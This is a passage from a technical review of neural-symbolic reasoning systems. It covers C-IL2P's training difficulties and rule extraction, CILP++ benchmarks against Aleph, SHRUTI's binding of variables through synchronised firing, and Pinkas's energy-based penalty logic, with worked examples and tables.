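| 4 | false | true | 3 | false | false | true |

Rule 2 fires in the first pass only because D has not yet reached the input. In the second pass D reaches it, the total for hidden unit 2 falls to −4.2, and B switches off. A switches on in that same pass because it still depends on the old value of B, so stopping there would give the wrong answer. A switches off in the third pass. The fourth pass changes nothing, so the network is stable and the answer is no. E makes D true, D blocks B, and A cannot follow without B.

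The number of passes depends on the length of the reasoning chain, not the size of the program. Shastri and Ajjanagadde wanted the same property in their model of common sense, but C-IL2P has it only for propositional rules.

### What exactness costs in training

The bound on W causes more difficulty as programs grow. This sigmoid's slope at activation y is ½(1 − y²), so training can change one of the two cases below much more easily than the other.

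| | M = 3 | M = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| A_min must exceed | 0.5 | 0.961 |
| Chosen A_min | 0.6 | 0.97 |
| Smallest permitted W | 6.9 | 17.8 |
| Slope at A_min | 0.32 | 0.03 |

A program reaches M = 50 with a single rule of fifty conditions, or with fifty alternative rules for one conclusion. The slope at A_min is then roughly a tenth of its value in the smaller program. This is the largest slope a unit can have while its state is clearly true or false, because the slope keeps falling as the activation moves towards 1 or −1. Most units have activations far beyond A_min. If half of the fifty conditions hold and half fail, the hidden unit's total input is about −859, and the slope is too small for a standard 64-bit number to represent. Backpropagation multiplies every correction by this slope, so such an example cannot change the rule.

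A designer can reduce the weight by setting a stricter threshold for what counts as true. With M at 50 and A_min at 0.99, W needs to be only 7.1, but the slope at A_min drops to 0.01. Increasing β doesn't help, because W shrinks by the same factor and the unit saturates just as much. A better remedy is to let the weight vary between rules. d'Avila Garcez and colleagues note that they used one weight for the whole network only for simplicity. With A_min at 0.97, a rule with two conditions would need an input weight of just 4.4, even in a program that also contains a rule with fifty, though the longer rule would still have the same problem.

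França and colleagues ran into this conflict in practice. Depending on the rules, C-IL2P's initial weights could be so large that the slope of the sigmoid approached zero and the network could not train properly. Their successor system, CILP++, rescales the weights before training by dividing those entering each layer by the largest weight in the network and by the square root of the number of units in the previous layer. In the three-rule example, this reduces the input weights from 7 to 0.5 and the threshold of hidden unit 2 from 11.2 to 0.8. When all three conditions of rule 2 hold, the unit's total falls from 9.8 to 0.7, and its slope rises from about 0.0001 to 0.44. But its output is now 0.34, well below the 0.6 that counts as true. The output still has the correct sign, so the rule remains a sensible starting point for training, but the network no longer meets the conditions of the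 proof.

### Why the proof does not survive training

Even without rescaling, the proof applies only to the network that the translation produces, because it assumes that every weight is W, −W or 0 and every threshold lies at the calculated midpoint. Like KBANN, C-IL2P prepares for training by adding zero-weight connections, optional extra units and small random changes to the weights. d'Avila Garcez and colleagues warn that these changes must be small enough not to disturb the rules, but backpropagation is not restricted in this way. After training, activations can fall between −A_min and A_min, which is impossible in the original network, and d'Avila Garcez and colleagues recommend reading them as "unknown".

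Training can also undo the guarantee that the network settles. The new connections run from every input to every rule, so an acyclic program can turn into one with loops. For example, training may give the connection from input D to hidden unit 3 a negative weight stronger than the positive weight from E, so that D blocks its own rule. If E is true, D then switches on and off indefinitely. The feedback connections stay fixed at 1 and training corrects single passes, so the procedure does not penalise these loops.

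Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved more generally in 1989 that a network with one hidden layer can approximate essentially any function between lists of numbers if it has enough hidden units. For any propositional program, some setting of the weights therefore computes T_P, even if nobody has written the program down. The theorem does not show that backpropagation will find that setting from a limited number of examples.

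### Tests on DNA and power-plant faults

C-IL2P's designers tested it on the same two DNA problems as KBANN. For promoters, they too left out one sequence at a time. That would have taken too much computation for the much larger splice-junction set, so they drew 1,000 examples at random and divided them into ten parts, training on 900 and testing on 100 each time. When França and colleagues reran the promoter test in 2013, C-IL2P classified 92.48% of the sequences correctly, making about eight errors. KBANN's results are not directly comparable, because Towell and Shavlik scored errors more leniently. The splice-junction sample was also too small to show whether C-IL2P's rules would become a handicap as KBANN's had, because plain networks clearly overtook KBANN only with larger training sets.

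*Applying the Connectionist Inductive Learning and Logic Programming System*, by d'Avila Garcez, Zaverucha and da Silva, describes a smaller experiment that tested noise directly by diagnosing faults in a simplified power plant with two generators, two transformers and two transmission lines. Each line has six alarms and each transformer has three. For example, a short circuit on line 1 close to the plant should set off three alarms, which show that the breaker has opened, that the current is too high and that the fault is nearby (the "instantaneous" alarm). Equipment can fail, so the network should recognise the fault even if the breaker alarm does not go off.

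The researchers generated 92 patterns with a single fault and 70 with several faults, and removed one characteristic alarm from each. The network diagnosed 97% of them correctly and learned in fewer iterations than a plain network. A strict rule that required all three alarms would have failed on every such pattern, so training did add tolerance that the rules lacked. But the patterns were simulated and the noise was very mild, with one alarm missing and no false alarms. The researchers called the results preliminary and gave no accuracy for a plain network on the same patterns, so the 97% could come from backpropagation alone.

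D'Avila Garcez and colleagues extended C-IL2P with explicit negation, which lets it distinguish missing data from a statement known to be false. In John McCarthy's example, a school bus may cross a railway line unless a train is coming. Under the rule "cross if not train", the bus crosses whenever the program has no record of a train, even if nobody has looked. The extended system has separate units for "train" and "no train", and the bus crosses only if the "no train" unit is on. If neither unit is on, the answer is unknown. If the rules contradict each other, both units can be on, and the network settles with both statements true. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues suggest treating such a contradiction as a signal to ask the user or to train the network further. They can also rank conflicting rules, so that fingerprints override an alibi, by adding a negative connection from the stronger rule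 to the opposite conclusion. The ranking is all or nothing, so it cannot express that the fingerprint evidence is 80% reliable.

### Recovering the rules

The last stage of C-IL2P's cycle is rule extraction. Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, studied its soundness and completeness. Extraction is sound if every rule it produces is true of the network, and complete if it produces all of the network's rules.

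Testing every possible input would guarantee soundness and completeness, but there are about 2 × 10³⁴ possible sequences of the length used in the promoter test. Garcez and colleagues reduce the search by ordering the inputs. If the network derives A from B and C, and further true inputs can only help A, then there is no need to test B, C and E together. This shortcut requires each input to always push in the same direction, as it does in what they call regular networks, where all the connections leaving a unit have the same sign. They proved that their method is sound and complete for these networks.

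The three-rule network above is regular before training. A network for the rules "r if p, not q" and "r if q, not p" is not, because p supports one rule and blocks the other. Training makes most networks irregular, because connections that started at zero can become slightly positive or negative. The algorithm divides an irregular network into regular parts, extracts rules from each and combines them. The combined rules are still sound, but D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (1998) acknowledged in an earlier report that "we have to drop completeness".

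This matters most in safety-critical uses such as fault diagnosis, which C-IL2P's designers had in mind. An engineer can rely on each extracted rule, but the network may also raise an alarm under conditions that no extracted rule covers. Garcez and colleagues found very high agreement between the rules and the networks in their tests. By 2013, França and colleagues were more cautious, describing the procedure as very computationally demanding and calling for further study of how faithful its rules would be for the much larger networks of CILP++.

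### Turning relations into columns

All these networks are propositional, and first-order versions of the Core Method needed a different approach. CILP++ kept C-IL2P's simple network and changed the data through propositionalisation, which turns each example about related individuals into a list of zeros and ones.

França and colleagues explain it with a family. The known facts are that mom1 is the mother of daughter1, that daughter1 is the wife of husband1, and that daughter2 is the wife of husband2. One example states that mom1 is the mother-in-law of husband1, and another that daughter1 is not the mother-in-law of husband2. For each example, CILP++ collects the facts that connect to its individuals and replaces the names with variables. The result is a "bottom clause", the most specific rule that fits the example:

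```
mother-in-law(A, B)       if   mother(A, C), wife(C, B)
not mother-in-law(A, B)   if   wife(A, C)
```

Every distinct condition becomes a column. With the columns mother(A, C), wife(C, B) and wife(A, C), the first example is (1, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 1). An ordinary network can learn from these lists, and what it learns applies to any family because the columns use variables instead of names. But the network treats the columns as unrelated features. The list (1, 1, 0) does not show that the daughter in the first column is also the wife in the second.

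França and colleagues compared CILP++ on seven datasets with Aleph, an established program that searches directly for first-order rules that fit the examples. Mutagenesis concerns molecules that may cause genetic mutations, KRK concerns chess positions with a king and rook against a king, and UW-CSE concerns people in a university department. The other four compare possible drugs for Alzheimer's disease. Each dataset had 188 to 1,236 examples and gave 60 to 1,363 columns. The CILP++ figures below are for the setting that França and colleagues judged best overall.

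| Dataset | Examples | Aleph accuracy | CILP++ accuracy | Aleph time | CILP++ time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenesis | 188 | 80.9% | 91.7% | 8 min | 11 min |
| KRK | 996 | 99.6% | 98.3% | 11 min | 5 min |
| UW-CSE | 339 | 84.9% | 66.2% | 46 min | 9 min |
| Alzheimer's, amine | 686 | 78.7% | 79.0% | 1 h 31 min | 1 h 24 min |
| Alzheimer's, acetyl | 1,236 | 69.5% | 63.6% | 8 h 6 min | 4 h 20 min |
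| Alzheimer's, memory | 642 | 68.6% | 60.4% | 3 h 48 min | 1 h 42 min |
| Alzheimer's, toxic | 886 | 80.5% | 79.9% | 6 h 2 min | 3 h 5 min |

Aleph was significantly more accurate than CILP++ on four datasets and significantly less accurate on one, so França and colleagues are generous to CILP++ when they describe the two as comparable. On UW-CSE, two thirds of the examples are negative, so labelling every example negative would have scored 66.7%, slightly more than CILP++. The bottom clauses for that dataset were so large that the researchers had to truncate them, which discarded much of the information. Balancing the classes with artificial examples raised CILP++'s accuracy to between 73% and 94%, depending on the settings, but the researchers had no equivalent procedure for Aleph and could not compare the two systems.

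CILP++ was faster than Aleph on six of the seven datasets, often by about half. Stopping training early made it faster still, cutting the time on the toxicity data from three hours to 13 minutes, but accuracy there fell to 67.6%. These times cover building, training and testing but not rule extraction, which Aleph doesn't need because its output is already a set of readable rules.

The experiments also cast doubt on how much C-IL2P's exact translation contributed. The setting in the table builds its initial network from the bottom clauses of 2.5% of the training examples, so it contains no expert knowledge beyond what the examples include. França and colleagues compared this with networks that had random weights and only two hidden units, which were slightly better on three datasets and slightly worse on four. The largest difference was under four points. On KRK and Mutagenesis, they gave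 the same columns to C4.5, a standard program that learns decision trees, and it scored 98.8% and 85.4% in about two minutes each. Much of the accuracy therefore came from the conversion into columns. The researchers also observed that inserted rules tend to fade during training, so they presented the rules to the network again as examples.

Extracting rules from the networks became harder, because a rule over separate columns has no clear first-order meaning. In *Neural Relational Learning Through Semi-Propositionalization of Bottom Clauses*, França, Zaverucha and Garcez (2015) proposed keeping conditions together if they share a variable that does not appear in the conclusion. The pair mother(A, C) and wife(C, B) then becomes a single column meaning "A has a daughter married to B". On the four Alzheimer's datasets, this reduced the number of columns and raised accuracy by about three points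 on all but one, where accuracy was unchanged. The new columns can be read as first-order conditions, but they left extracting rules from the trained networks to future work.

### Wrong labels

Neural networks are reputed to tolerate noise, and França tested this in the dissertation that introduced CILP++, *Aprendizado Relacional Através do Uso de Cláusulas Mais Específicas no Sistema C-IL2P* (2012). He reversed the positive and negative labels of 10%, 20% and 30% of the training examples in the amine and toxicity data, then compared two versions of CILP++ with Aleph.

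Aleph was more accurate than CILP++ at every level of noise. With early stopping, CILP++ fell close to 50%, the accuracy of guessing on these balanced datasets. With standard training it did better, and its accuracy declined more slowly than Aleph's as the noise increased. França concluded that CILP++ was not robust to wrong labels. He had expected the test to be difficult, because neural networks are usually said to tolerate small errors in the inputs, and he saw no fair way to add such errors to relational data for both systems.

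Aleph's settings probably explain part of its lead. It accepted any rule that was right for at least 70% of the examples it covered, so a few reversed labels did not force it to give up a good rule. Aleph applies its rules as strictly as C-IL2P does, but its learning procedure explicitly allows for exceptions. CILP++ relied on backpropagation to average out the label errors, but each dataset had over a thousand columns and fewer than nine hundred examples, so the network could easily fit the wrong labels too.

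## SHRUTI: binding variables through synchronised firing

CILP++ turned relations into separate columns because its network could not carry an individual from one condition of a rule to another. A network from the University of Pennsylvania, later named SHRUTI, had been able to do this since about 1990. Shastri and Ajjanagadde's early report on it, *A Connectionist System for Rule Based Reasoning with Multi-Place Predicates and Variables*, begins with McCarthy's complaint about propositional networks and Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that networks cannot be systematic. SHRUTI answers both by using the timing of signals to track which individual fills which role.

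### Individuals as moments in a cycle

A predicate is the name of a relation, such as *gives*. In SHRUTI, each predicate has its own cluster of units, with one unit for each role. The cluster for *gives* has units for the giver, the recipient and the object, and the clusters for *owns* and *can-sell* have two role units each. Each individual also has its own unit, so the representation is local.

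Active units fire in short pulses that repeat in a regular cycle. Shastri and Ajjanagadde suggest a cycle of about 10 milliseconds and a pulse of about 1 millisecond as biologically plausible values. Two units are in phase if their pulses coincide in every cycle, and an individual fills a role when its unit fires in phase with the role's unit. "John gave Mary the book" then looks like this:

```
phase 1:   john   giver
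phase 2:   mary   recipient
phase 3:   book   object of gives
```

"Mary gave John the book" activates the same six units, but mary fires with giver and john fires with recipient. The bindings depend only on which units share a phase, not on the order of the phases.

A rule is a set of connections between roles. For "owns(y, z) if gives(x, y, z)", one connection runs from the recipient of gives to the owner, and another runs from the object of gives to the object of owns. The giver has no outgoing connection. Role units fire in phase with their input, so if the recipient unit fires in phase with Mary, the owner unit does too, one cycle later. The same connections would work for Susan or anyone else. Mary can be recipient, owner and potential seller at once and still take up only one phase.

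This avoids the growth that comes with grounding. The three predicates need seven role units and a few control units, however many individuals there are. A thousand individuals add only a thousand units. The network also encodes each rule only once, so a change to it applies to both Mary and John.

### Tracing a query

Given the fact that John gave Mary the book, the network passes activity forwards from *gives* to *owns* and then to *can-sell*. To answer a question, it passes activity backwards from the conclusion to possible reasons for it. *Seeking coherent explanations* (Shastri and Wendelken, 2000) describes the two kinds of control unit that make this possible. A predicate's enabler is active while the network searches for support for a statement, and its collector becomes active when the network finds support. Enablers and roles pass activity from a rule's conclusion to its conditions,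 and collectors pass it from the conditions back to the conclusion.

Suppose the network stores the fact gives(john, mary, book) and a rule that buyers own what they buy. To ask "can Mary sell the book?", the user activates the enabler of can-sell, then makes the potential seller fire with mary in phase 1 and the object fire with book in phase 2.

| Cycle | New roles in phase 1, with mary | New roles in phase 2, with book | Question now active |
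|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | potential seller | object of can-sell | Can Mary sell the book? |
| 1 | owner | object of owns | Does Mary own the book? |
| 2 | recipient, buyer | object of gives, object of buys | Did someone give Mary the book, or did she buy it? |

The earlier roles keep firing, so by cycle 2 mary fires in phase with four roles. Each stored fact is a small subnetwork that detects a pattern in time and connects its predicate's enabler to the collector. The fact about John's gift requires any active recipient to fire with mary and any active object to fire with book, and both do. The giver role is silent because the query does not mention a giver, so it causes no conflict. The fact switches on the collector of gives, which switches on the collector of owns and then that of can-sell, so the answer is yes.

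If the question had been whether John can sell the book, the recipient role would have fired with john, the stored fact would not have matched, and the collector of can-sell would have stayed off. In this basic design, an inactive collector means that the network found no support for the statement, not that it found the statement false. Later versions have separate collectors for yes and no. They also assign a free phase to an unmentioned participant, such as the giver, so that the network can reason about "some person" before that person is identified.

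### Speed and the number of rules

Each rule takes about one cycle to apply. Forward inference from gives to can-sell therefore takes about 20 milliseconds, and a query takes roughly twice as long because activity has to travel out and back. The network explores all possible chains in parallel, so response time depends on the length of the shortest successful chain, and adding more rules does not increase it. Unlike C-IL2P's rules, SHRUTI's can contain variables.

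A large network would lose this advantage on an ordinary computer, which simulates only a few units at a time. D. R. Mani, working with Shastri, therefore moved SHRUTI to two massively parallel computers and tested it on knowledge bases of up to half a million rules and facts. On the Connection Machine CM-2, where all processors carry out the same instruction at once, simple queries took from a few seconds to tens of seconds. The version for the CM-5, whose processors work independently, was called SHRUTI-CM5 and ran a hundred to a thousand times faster.

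Half a million is fewer than the millions of rules and facts that Shastri and Ajjanagadde expected common sense to need, but far more than any of the networks in the DNA experiments contained. The number of rules was evidently not what limited SHRUTI. But Mani's knowledge bases were random, so the tests measured speed, not whether the answers would be useful. Nobody had half a million rules about everyday life in SHRUTI's format, and the network could not generate them.

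### What the timing scheme excludes

The number of phases limits how many individuals the network can reason about at once. A 10-millisecond cycle has room for ten 1-millisecond pulses, but the timing of real units would drift, so Shastri and Ajjanagadde recommend about seven individuals to leave some space between pulses. Above seven, bindings may start to interfere with one another, and near ten the interference becomes severe. A longer cycle would hold more individuals but slow each step of reasoning. The number of bindings has no comparable limit, so the network can hold hundreds of statements as long as they concern the same few individuals.

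The network can also hold only a limited number of instances of each predicate at once. Suppose John gives Mary the book while Susan gives Tom a car. With only one cluster for gives, the recipient unit would fire with both mary and tom, and the object unit with both book and car. Nothing would show who received what, so the ghost facts described earlier would return. Mani and Shastri's solution, in *A Connectionist Solution to the Multiple Instantiation Problem Using Temporal Synchrony* (1992), allows up to k instances of each predicate at a time, where the designer fixes k in advance. Recursive rules use up these instances quickly, because they need another one each time they apply the same predicate to different individuals.

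SHRUTI also rules out some quite ordinary rules. When it answers queries, a variable that appears more than once among a rule's conditions must also appear in the conclusion, where the query can bind it to an individual. The mother-in-law rule from the CILP++ example breaks this condition:

```
mother-in-law(A, B)   if   mother(A, C), wife(C, B)
```

In that example, mom1 is the mother of daughter1, and daughter2 is the wife of husband2. The query of whether mom1 is the mother-in-law of husband2 binds A and B but leaves C open. The network would find that mom1 has a child and that husband2 has a wife, and it would wrongly answer yes. To avoid the mistake, it would have to compare all of mom1's children with everyone married to husband2, which passing phases along does not do. The work on SHRUTI led to a conjecture that any network with similar speed and economy must exclude such rules when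 it reasons backwards from a query.

SHRUTI also lacks function symbols. Each level of nesting in an expression such as mother-of(mother-of(mary)) refers to another individual, who would need her own phase. Nesting can continue indefinitely, but the cycle has only about seven phases, so a few levels would fill it.

### Why ordinary backpropagation did not fit

SHRUTI's original units are binary threshold units that respond to phase. Like the units of the original Core Method, their output has no slope that gradient descent can use. Replacing the threshold with a sigmoid would not be enough, because the timing of a unit's output, rather than its level, shows which individual it is bound to. If owner fires with john when it should fire with mary, its timing is wrong, and a small change in a weight does not gradually shift a pulse from one phase to another.

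A SHRUTI rule also consists of several connections that must be consistent with one another. If a training method strengthened the path between collectors but connected the recipient role to the wrong role, the network would bind the wrong person with high confidence. Because each unit in KBANN and C-IL2P stood for a complete statement, those systems could add weak connections almost anywhere and let training adjust them.

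The researchers also had a scientific reason to look for alternatives to backpropagation. In *Acquisition of concepts and causal rules in SHRUTI*, Wendelken and Shastri (2003) call it powerful but note that its plausibility as a brain mechanism is controversial. By then, SHRUTI had weighted connections and graded activity, and it supported supervised learning, in which a trainer supplies the correct answers. Researchers used this to fine-tune the strengths of existing links between causes and effects.

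### From certain rules to graded evidence

Shastri and Ajjanagadde had said from the start that strict rules were not essential to their design. Later versions let the activity of a collector stand for a degree of belief, which separates the strength of the evidence from the phase that identifies the individual. Shastri and Wendelken show how weights can then carry probabilities. Let C be a possible cause of an observed event E. Activity starts at the collector of E with the value 1 and passes through three weighted connections:

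```
collector of E → enabler of E:     1 / P(E)
enabler of E   → enabler of C:     P(E | C)
enabler of C   → collector of C:   P(C)

activity at the collector of C  =  P(E | C) · P(C) / P(E)  =  P(C | E)
```

The last step applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reasoning from an effect to its cause. Suppose Mary has a 20% chance of owning a given book and a 10% chance of having received it as a gift, and that 80% of recipients still own their gifts. If Mary turns out to own the book, the activity is 1/0.2 = 5 at the first enabler, 5 × 0.8 = 4 at the second and 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 at the collector for the gift, which represents a 40% belief that the book was a gift.

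The result is exact in this simple case. If the network has evidence for both a cause and an effect of C, no unit has all the information it needs locally, and the usual way of combining the evidence gives too low a value. Shastri and Wendelken partly correct this by briefly strengthening connections that receive activity from both directions. They also add inhibitory connections between competing causes, so that strong support for one explanation weakens the others.

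Shastri and Wendelken demonstrated the system on a three-sentence story: "John fell in the hallway. Tom had cleaned it. He got hurt." After the first sentence, tripping was the leading explanation for the fall, because the designers had made it twice as likely as slipping. The second sentence made a wet floor likely. Within about 15 simulation cycles, or 600–750 milliseconds by their estimate, slipping had become much more active and tripping had begun to fade. The network also linked "it" to the hallway and "he" to John by merging phases that represented the same entity.

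This is much more flexible than hard inference, but the demonstration was very small. Shastri and Wendelken wrote the rules and chose the probabilities themselves. They also entered each sentence as a ready-made set of bindings, so the network never processed the words. An open-source version of SHRUTI later became part of CognitiveWeb's *Shruti* project, which also worked from input that was already structured. The project used SHRUTI to weigh evidence in models of arguments and to find where their uncertainty came from.

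### Learning rules from events

To let SHRUTI learn rules for itself, Wendelken and Shastri turned to Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when one unit helps to make another fire. Ordinary Hebbian learning records that two events go together but not which causes which. Their causal version looks at the order. If A is active and B then follows within a certain time, the connection from A's collector to B's collector gets stronger, and if B fails to follow, it gets weaker:

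```
B follows:           w  becomes  w + α(1 − w)
B does not follow:   w  becomes  w − αw
with α = 1 / (number of updates so far)
```

The weight always equals the proportion of cases in which B followed. If three out of four slips lead to a fall, the weight ends at 0.75. The connections between enablers run from B to A, but their weights also measure how often B follows A. Because α shrinks with experience, an old weight barely responds to new events. Wendelken and Shastri suggest a modified rule for changing conditions. Order in time is also weak evidence of cause, since two events may both follow from a third. Wendelken and Shastri call the method only a partial solution.

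Adjusting weights does not create new predicates or rules, so SHRUTI used recruitment learning, in which spare units with weak random connections take on a function when the right activity reaches them. But a SHRUTI rule needs a whole circuit of matching parts, and Wendelken and Shastri acknowledge that the chance of finding one in a random network quickly approaches zero as the circuit becomes more complex. They therefore assume that the network starts with many ready-made clusters, and argue that genes could plausibly build a brain with a few circuit patterns repeated many times. *Evolution of connections in SHRUTI networks*, a later study, offers some support, reporting that an evolutionary process could produce working networks from an indirect, gene-like description of their connections.

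Wendelken and Shastri tested their full learning system on a simulated footballer. The player has to get the ball, approach the goal and shoot, but fetching the ball takes the player away from the goal. The original network could not choose a first action because it treated having the ball and being near the goal as useless without each other. It needed a new concept that combined approaching the goal with already having the ball.

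The network had seven spare predicate clusters and seven spare rule clusters. After it simulated the three actions in the right order, most of the spare clusters had taken on a function. One set formed the useful new concept and its rule, one repeated what the network already knew, and three were wrong. One wrong rule was that a player who gets the ball, has it and shoots will score, wherever the goal is. Wendelken and Shastri then exposed the network to a series of generated events, and causal Hebbian learning weakened everything except the two accurate paths.

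They describe this as a preliminary test, and it leaves the hardest parts of learning to the designer. The network received events as active predicates such as "near goal", so it did not have to recognise anything. It also had to perform the actions in the correct order before it could learn why that order works, so it would have learned nothing if it had approached the goal before getting the ball.

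### A model of fast thinking and its critics

Shastri and Ajjanagadde designed SHRUTI to explain a human ability, and several of its limits look different given that aim. In their example, a version of Little Red Riding Hood, the wolf is about to attack when it hears woodcutters nearby and decides to wait. Readers understand this at once, but a full explanation needs a chain of steps: the girl will scream, the woodcutters will hear her, they will come to help, and they may hurt the wolf. Shastri and Ajjanagadde call such effortless inference reflexive reasoning.

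No system can derive every valid conclusion in time proportional to the length of its proof, and Shastri and Ajjanagadde compare such a system to a perpetual motion machine. A fast reasoner must give something up, and they wanted a model that gives up what people also find difficult. Its limit of about seven individuals fits a well-known psychological estimate of how many items people can keep in mind. In the 1993 article, they derive this working memory capacity from the slowest rhythm that units can sustain and the precision of their synchrony, so brain measurements could count against the model. If the model shares people's limits, as intended, then people should have to stop and think about cases like the mother-in-law rule, which it excludes.

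The defence is reasonable for the original model, which was never presented as able to learn from raw data, but it is weaker for the later versions. In 2000 Shastri and Wendelken themselves wrote that a system for understanding language must be able to learn from experience and scale to a very large causal model. One short story and one football problem are weak evidence by that standard.

Behavioral and Brain Sciences printed the 1993 article with commentaries. In one of them, the neurophysiologist Walter Freeman argued that the model's periodic oscillations were biologically implausible, although Shastri and Ajjanagadde had cited his work in 1990 as evidence that the brain uses rhythmic activity. His objection is a serious problem for the theory because its limits are derived from the length of a cycle. It is less damaging to the basic idea of binding, which requires units to fire together.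 Binding could still work with an uneven rhythm if all the units shared it, since the design has no central clock that would have to keep perfect time.

In 1996, Trent Lange and Michael Dyer continued the debate in the same journal by comparing synchrony with their own method, in which units pass along a distinctive activation value for each individual, called a signature, instead of a phase. Signatures do not have to share a short cycle, so they avoid SHRUTI's limit on the number of individuals. But Shastri and Ajjanagadde had assumed that the output of connectionist units is too imprecise to encode a name. Which method is better depends on whether the goal is to represent more individuals or to match neurons more closely.

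Luca Bonatti raised the older question of whether SHRUTI was a symbol system. Shastri replied that the model was "representational but nonclassical". It has units that stand for particular things, as symbols do, but no separate procedure that matches and rewrites statements, because inference happens as activity spreads through the connections. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still have answered that this is a symbol processor built from network parts. For the rules that SHRUTI accepts, the difference does not affect its answers.

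Crawford, Gingerich and Eliasmith later cited theoretical work suggesting that most proposed binding methods, including synchrony, would need an implausible amount of neural resources to cover the tens of thousands of words an adult knows. The number of units in SHRUTI grows only in proportion to its rules and facts, but each unit stands for a group of neurons, and each predicate and role needs its own. Shastri (2006) had defended synchrony against similar criticism, arguing that with the right basic representations it could handle large numbers of bindings, two instances of the same thing at once, and the transfer of temporary activity into long-term memory. But Shastri (2007) wrote that an efficient, large-scale reasoning system "has remained elusive".

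## Symmetric networks: logical inference as energy minimisation

In KBANN, C-IL2P and SHRUTI, activity travels along one-way connections from one statement to the next. Gadi Pinkas, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, instead used symmetric networks, in which the connection between two units has the same weight in both directions. Such a network has no fixed direction of reasoning, but starts in some state and changes one unit after another until it settles. *Symmetric Neural Networks and Propositional Logic Satisfiability* (Pinkas, 1991) used such a network to solve logical formulas, whose solutions were the network's lowest-energy states.

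Energy here is a number that depends on which units are on. If each unit Xᵢ is 0 or 1, wᵢⱼ is the weight between two units and θᵢ is a unit's bias, then

```
E = − (sum of wij·Xi·Xj over all pairs) − (sum of θi·Xi)
```

In a Hopfield network, a unit switches on if the weighted input from its neighbours plus its bias is at least zero, and off otherwise. Updating a unit this way never raises the network's energy. A Boltzmann machine instead switches a unit on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s/T)), where s is the unit's total input and T is a setting called the temperature, so it sometimes moves to a state of higher energy.

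### Two rules as an energy function

Take the rules "owned if given" and "can-sell if owned", with the letters G, O and S for given, owned and can-sell. The product G(1 − O) equals 1 if the goods were given but are not owned, which breaks the first rule, and 0 in every other case. O(1 − S) does the same for the second rule. Their sum counts the broken rules:

```
E = G(1 − O) + O(1 − S) = G + O − GO − OS
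```

This already has the form of a network's energy. The term −GO is a connection of weight 1 between given and owned, −OS is another between owned and can-sell, and the terms G and O are biases of −1.

| Given | Owned | Can-sell | Broken rules | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | none | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | second | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | first | 1 |
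| 1 | 0 | 1 | first | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | second | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | none | 0 |

The four states with energy 0 are the models of the two rules, the assignments of true and false that satisfy both. To query the network, the user fixes some units and lets the others settle. With given fixed at 1, the only state of energy 0 has owned and can-sell on. With can-sell fixed at 0, the only such state has given and owned off. The same connections therefore also support inference backwards, from "cannot be sold" to "was not given", whereas C-IL2P's rules work only forwards.

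But finding one model does not prove that a conclusion follows. If given is fixed at 0, three models remain, and the network may settle in one where the goods are owned, which shows only that ownership is possible. To prove that a gift can be sold, the user has to fix given at 1 and can-sell at 0 and show that the lowest energy is then 1. Exact inference therefore depends on finding the global minimum.

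### Hidden units for longer rules

The rule "owned if given, not lent" has three parts. With L for lent, its product is

```
G(1 − L)(1 − O) = G − GL − GO + GLO
```

The last term multiplies three variables, and a connection joins only two units. Pinkas's remedy is to add a hidden unit h:

```
GLO = GL + the lower value, for h = 0 or 1, of h(3 − 2G − 2L + 2O)
```

After substitution the two GL terms cancel, leaving

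```
E = G − GO + h(3 − 2G − 2L + 2O)
```

Every product now has two variables. The term G − GO is the penalty for breaking the simpler rule "owned if given". The bracket is negative only for goods that were given, were lent and are not owned, so the hidden unit h, which in effect represents the exception, switches on in that case and cancels the penalty.

A negative product of k variables needs just one hidden unit, with the term h(2k − 1 − 2(x₁ + … + x_k)). A positive product splits into a negative one and a shorter positive one, and the designer repeats the step until only pairs remain. For complicated formulas, Pinkas first named sub-formulas so that no piece had more than three variables. *Representing and Learning Propositional Logic in Symmetric Connectionist Networks* (Pinkas, 1993) reported that the translation takes time and space proportional to the length of the formula. The translation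 covers any propositional formula, including the cyclic rules that KBANN excludes.

### A price for breaking each rule

Each broken rule above adds a penalty of 1, but a designer can choose 5 or 1,000 instead. Pinkas (1991), in *Propositional Non-Monotonic Reasoning and Inconsistency in Symmetric Neural Networks*, called this system penalty logic. Each formula has a positive penalty, and a state's total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the formulas it violates. Markov logic networks later attached weights to first-order rules in a similar way.

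Pinkas's example concerns Richard Nixon, who was both a Republican and a Quaker:

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Nixon is a Republican | 1,000 |
| Nixon is a Quaker | 1,000 |
| Republicans are not pacifists | 10 |
| Quakers are pacifists | 10 |

As hard constraints, these rules contradict each other, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. In penalty logic, the two lowest-penalty states each have a penalty of 10. Nixon is a Republican and a Quaker in both states but a pacifist in only one, so the first two conclusions follow and the third remains undecided. If the Quaker rule had a penalty of 15, it would follow that Nixon is a pacifist.

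The penalties can also be read as probabilities. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Lang and Schiex (1994; online 2013), in *Penalty logic and its link with Dempster-Shafer theory*, showed that if each formula comes from an independent source that is faulty with probability p, the right penalty is −ln p. In the earlier example, a clerk typed Mary when John had given the book to Susan. If 5% of the clerk's entries are worthless, the entry has a penalty of 3.0. Suppose two witnesses name Susan, and each is unreliable 20% of the time. Their statements have penalties of 1.6 each, or 3.2 together. If only one person can have received the book, the clerk's entry is false in the state with the lowest total penalty, and the network's output is that Susan owns the book.

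By 1991 there was a clear account of how an exact logical network could tolerate bad facts and rules. Neither KBANN nor C-IL2P offered one this explicit. But the method requires numerical penalties. Pinkas's values of 1,000 and 10 are illustrative, and few experts could say whether a rule deserves 10 or 15, although the choice decides the Nixon case. Adding penalties also assumes that the sources fail independently. If both witnesses heard the story from the same neighbour, the total of 3.2 is too high.

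### Stuck in a local minimum

Penalties make it easy to build a network that settles on the wrong answer. Let "owned if given" cost 2 and "can-sell if owned" cost 4, and add a weak default, with a penalty of 1, that goods cannot be sold. With given fixed at 1, the costs are:

| Owned | Can-sell | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

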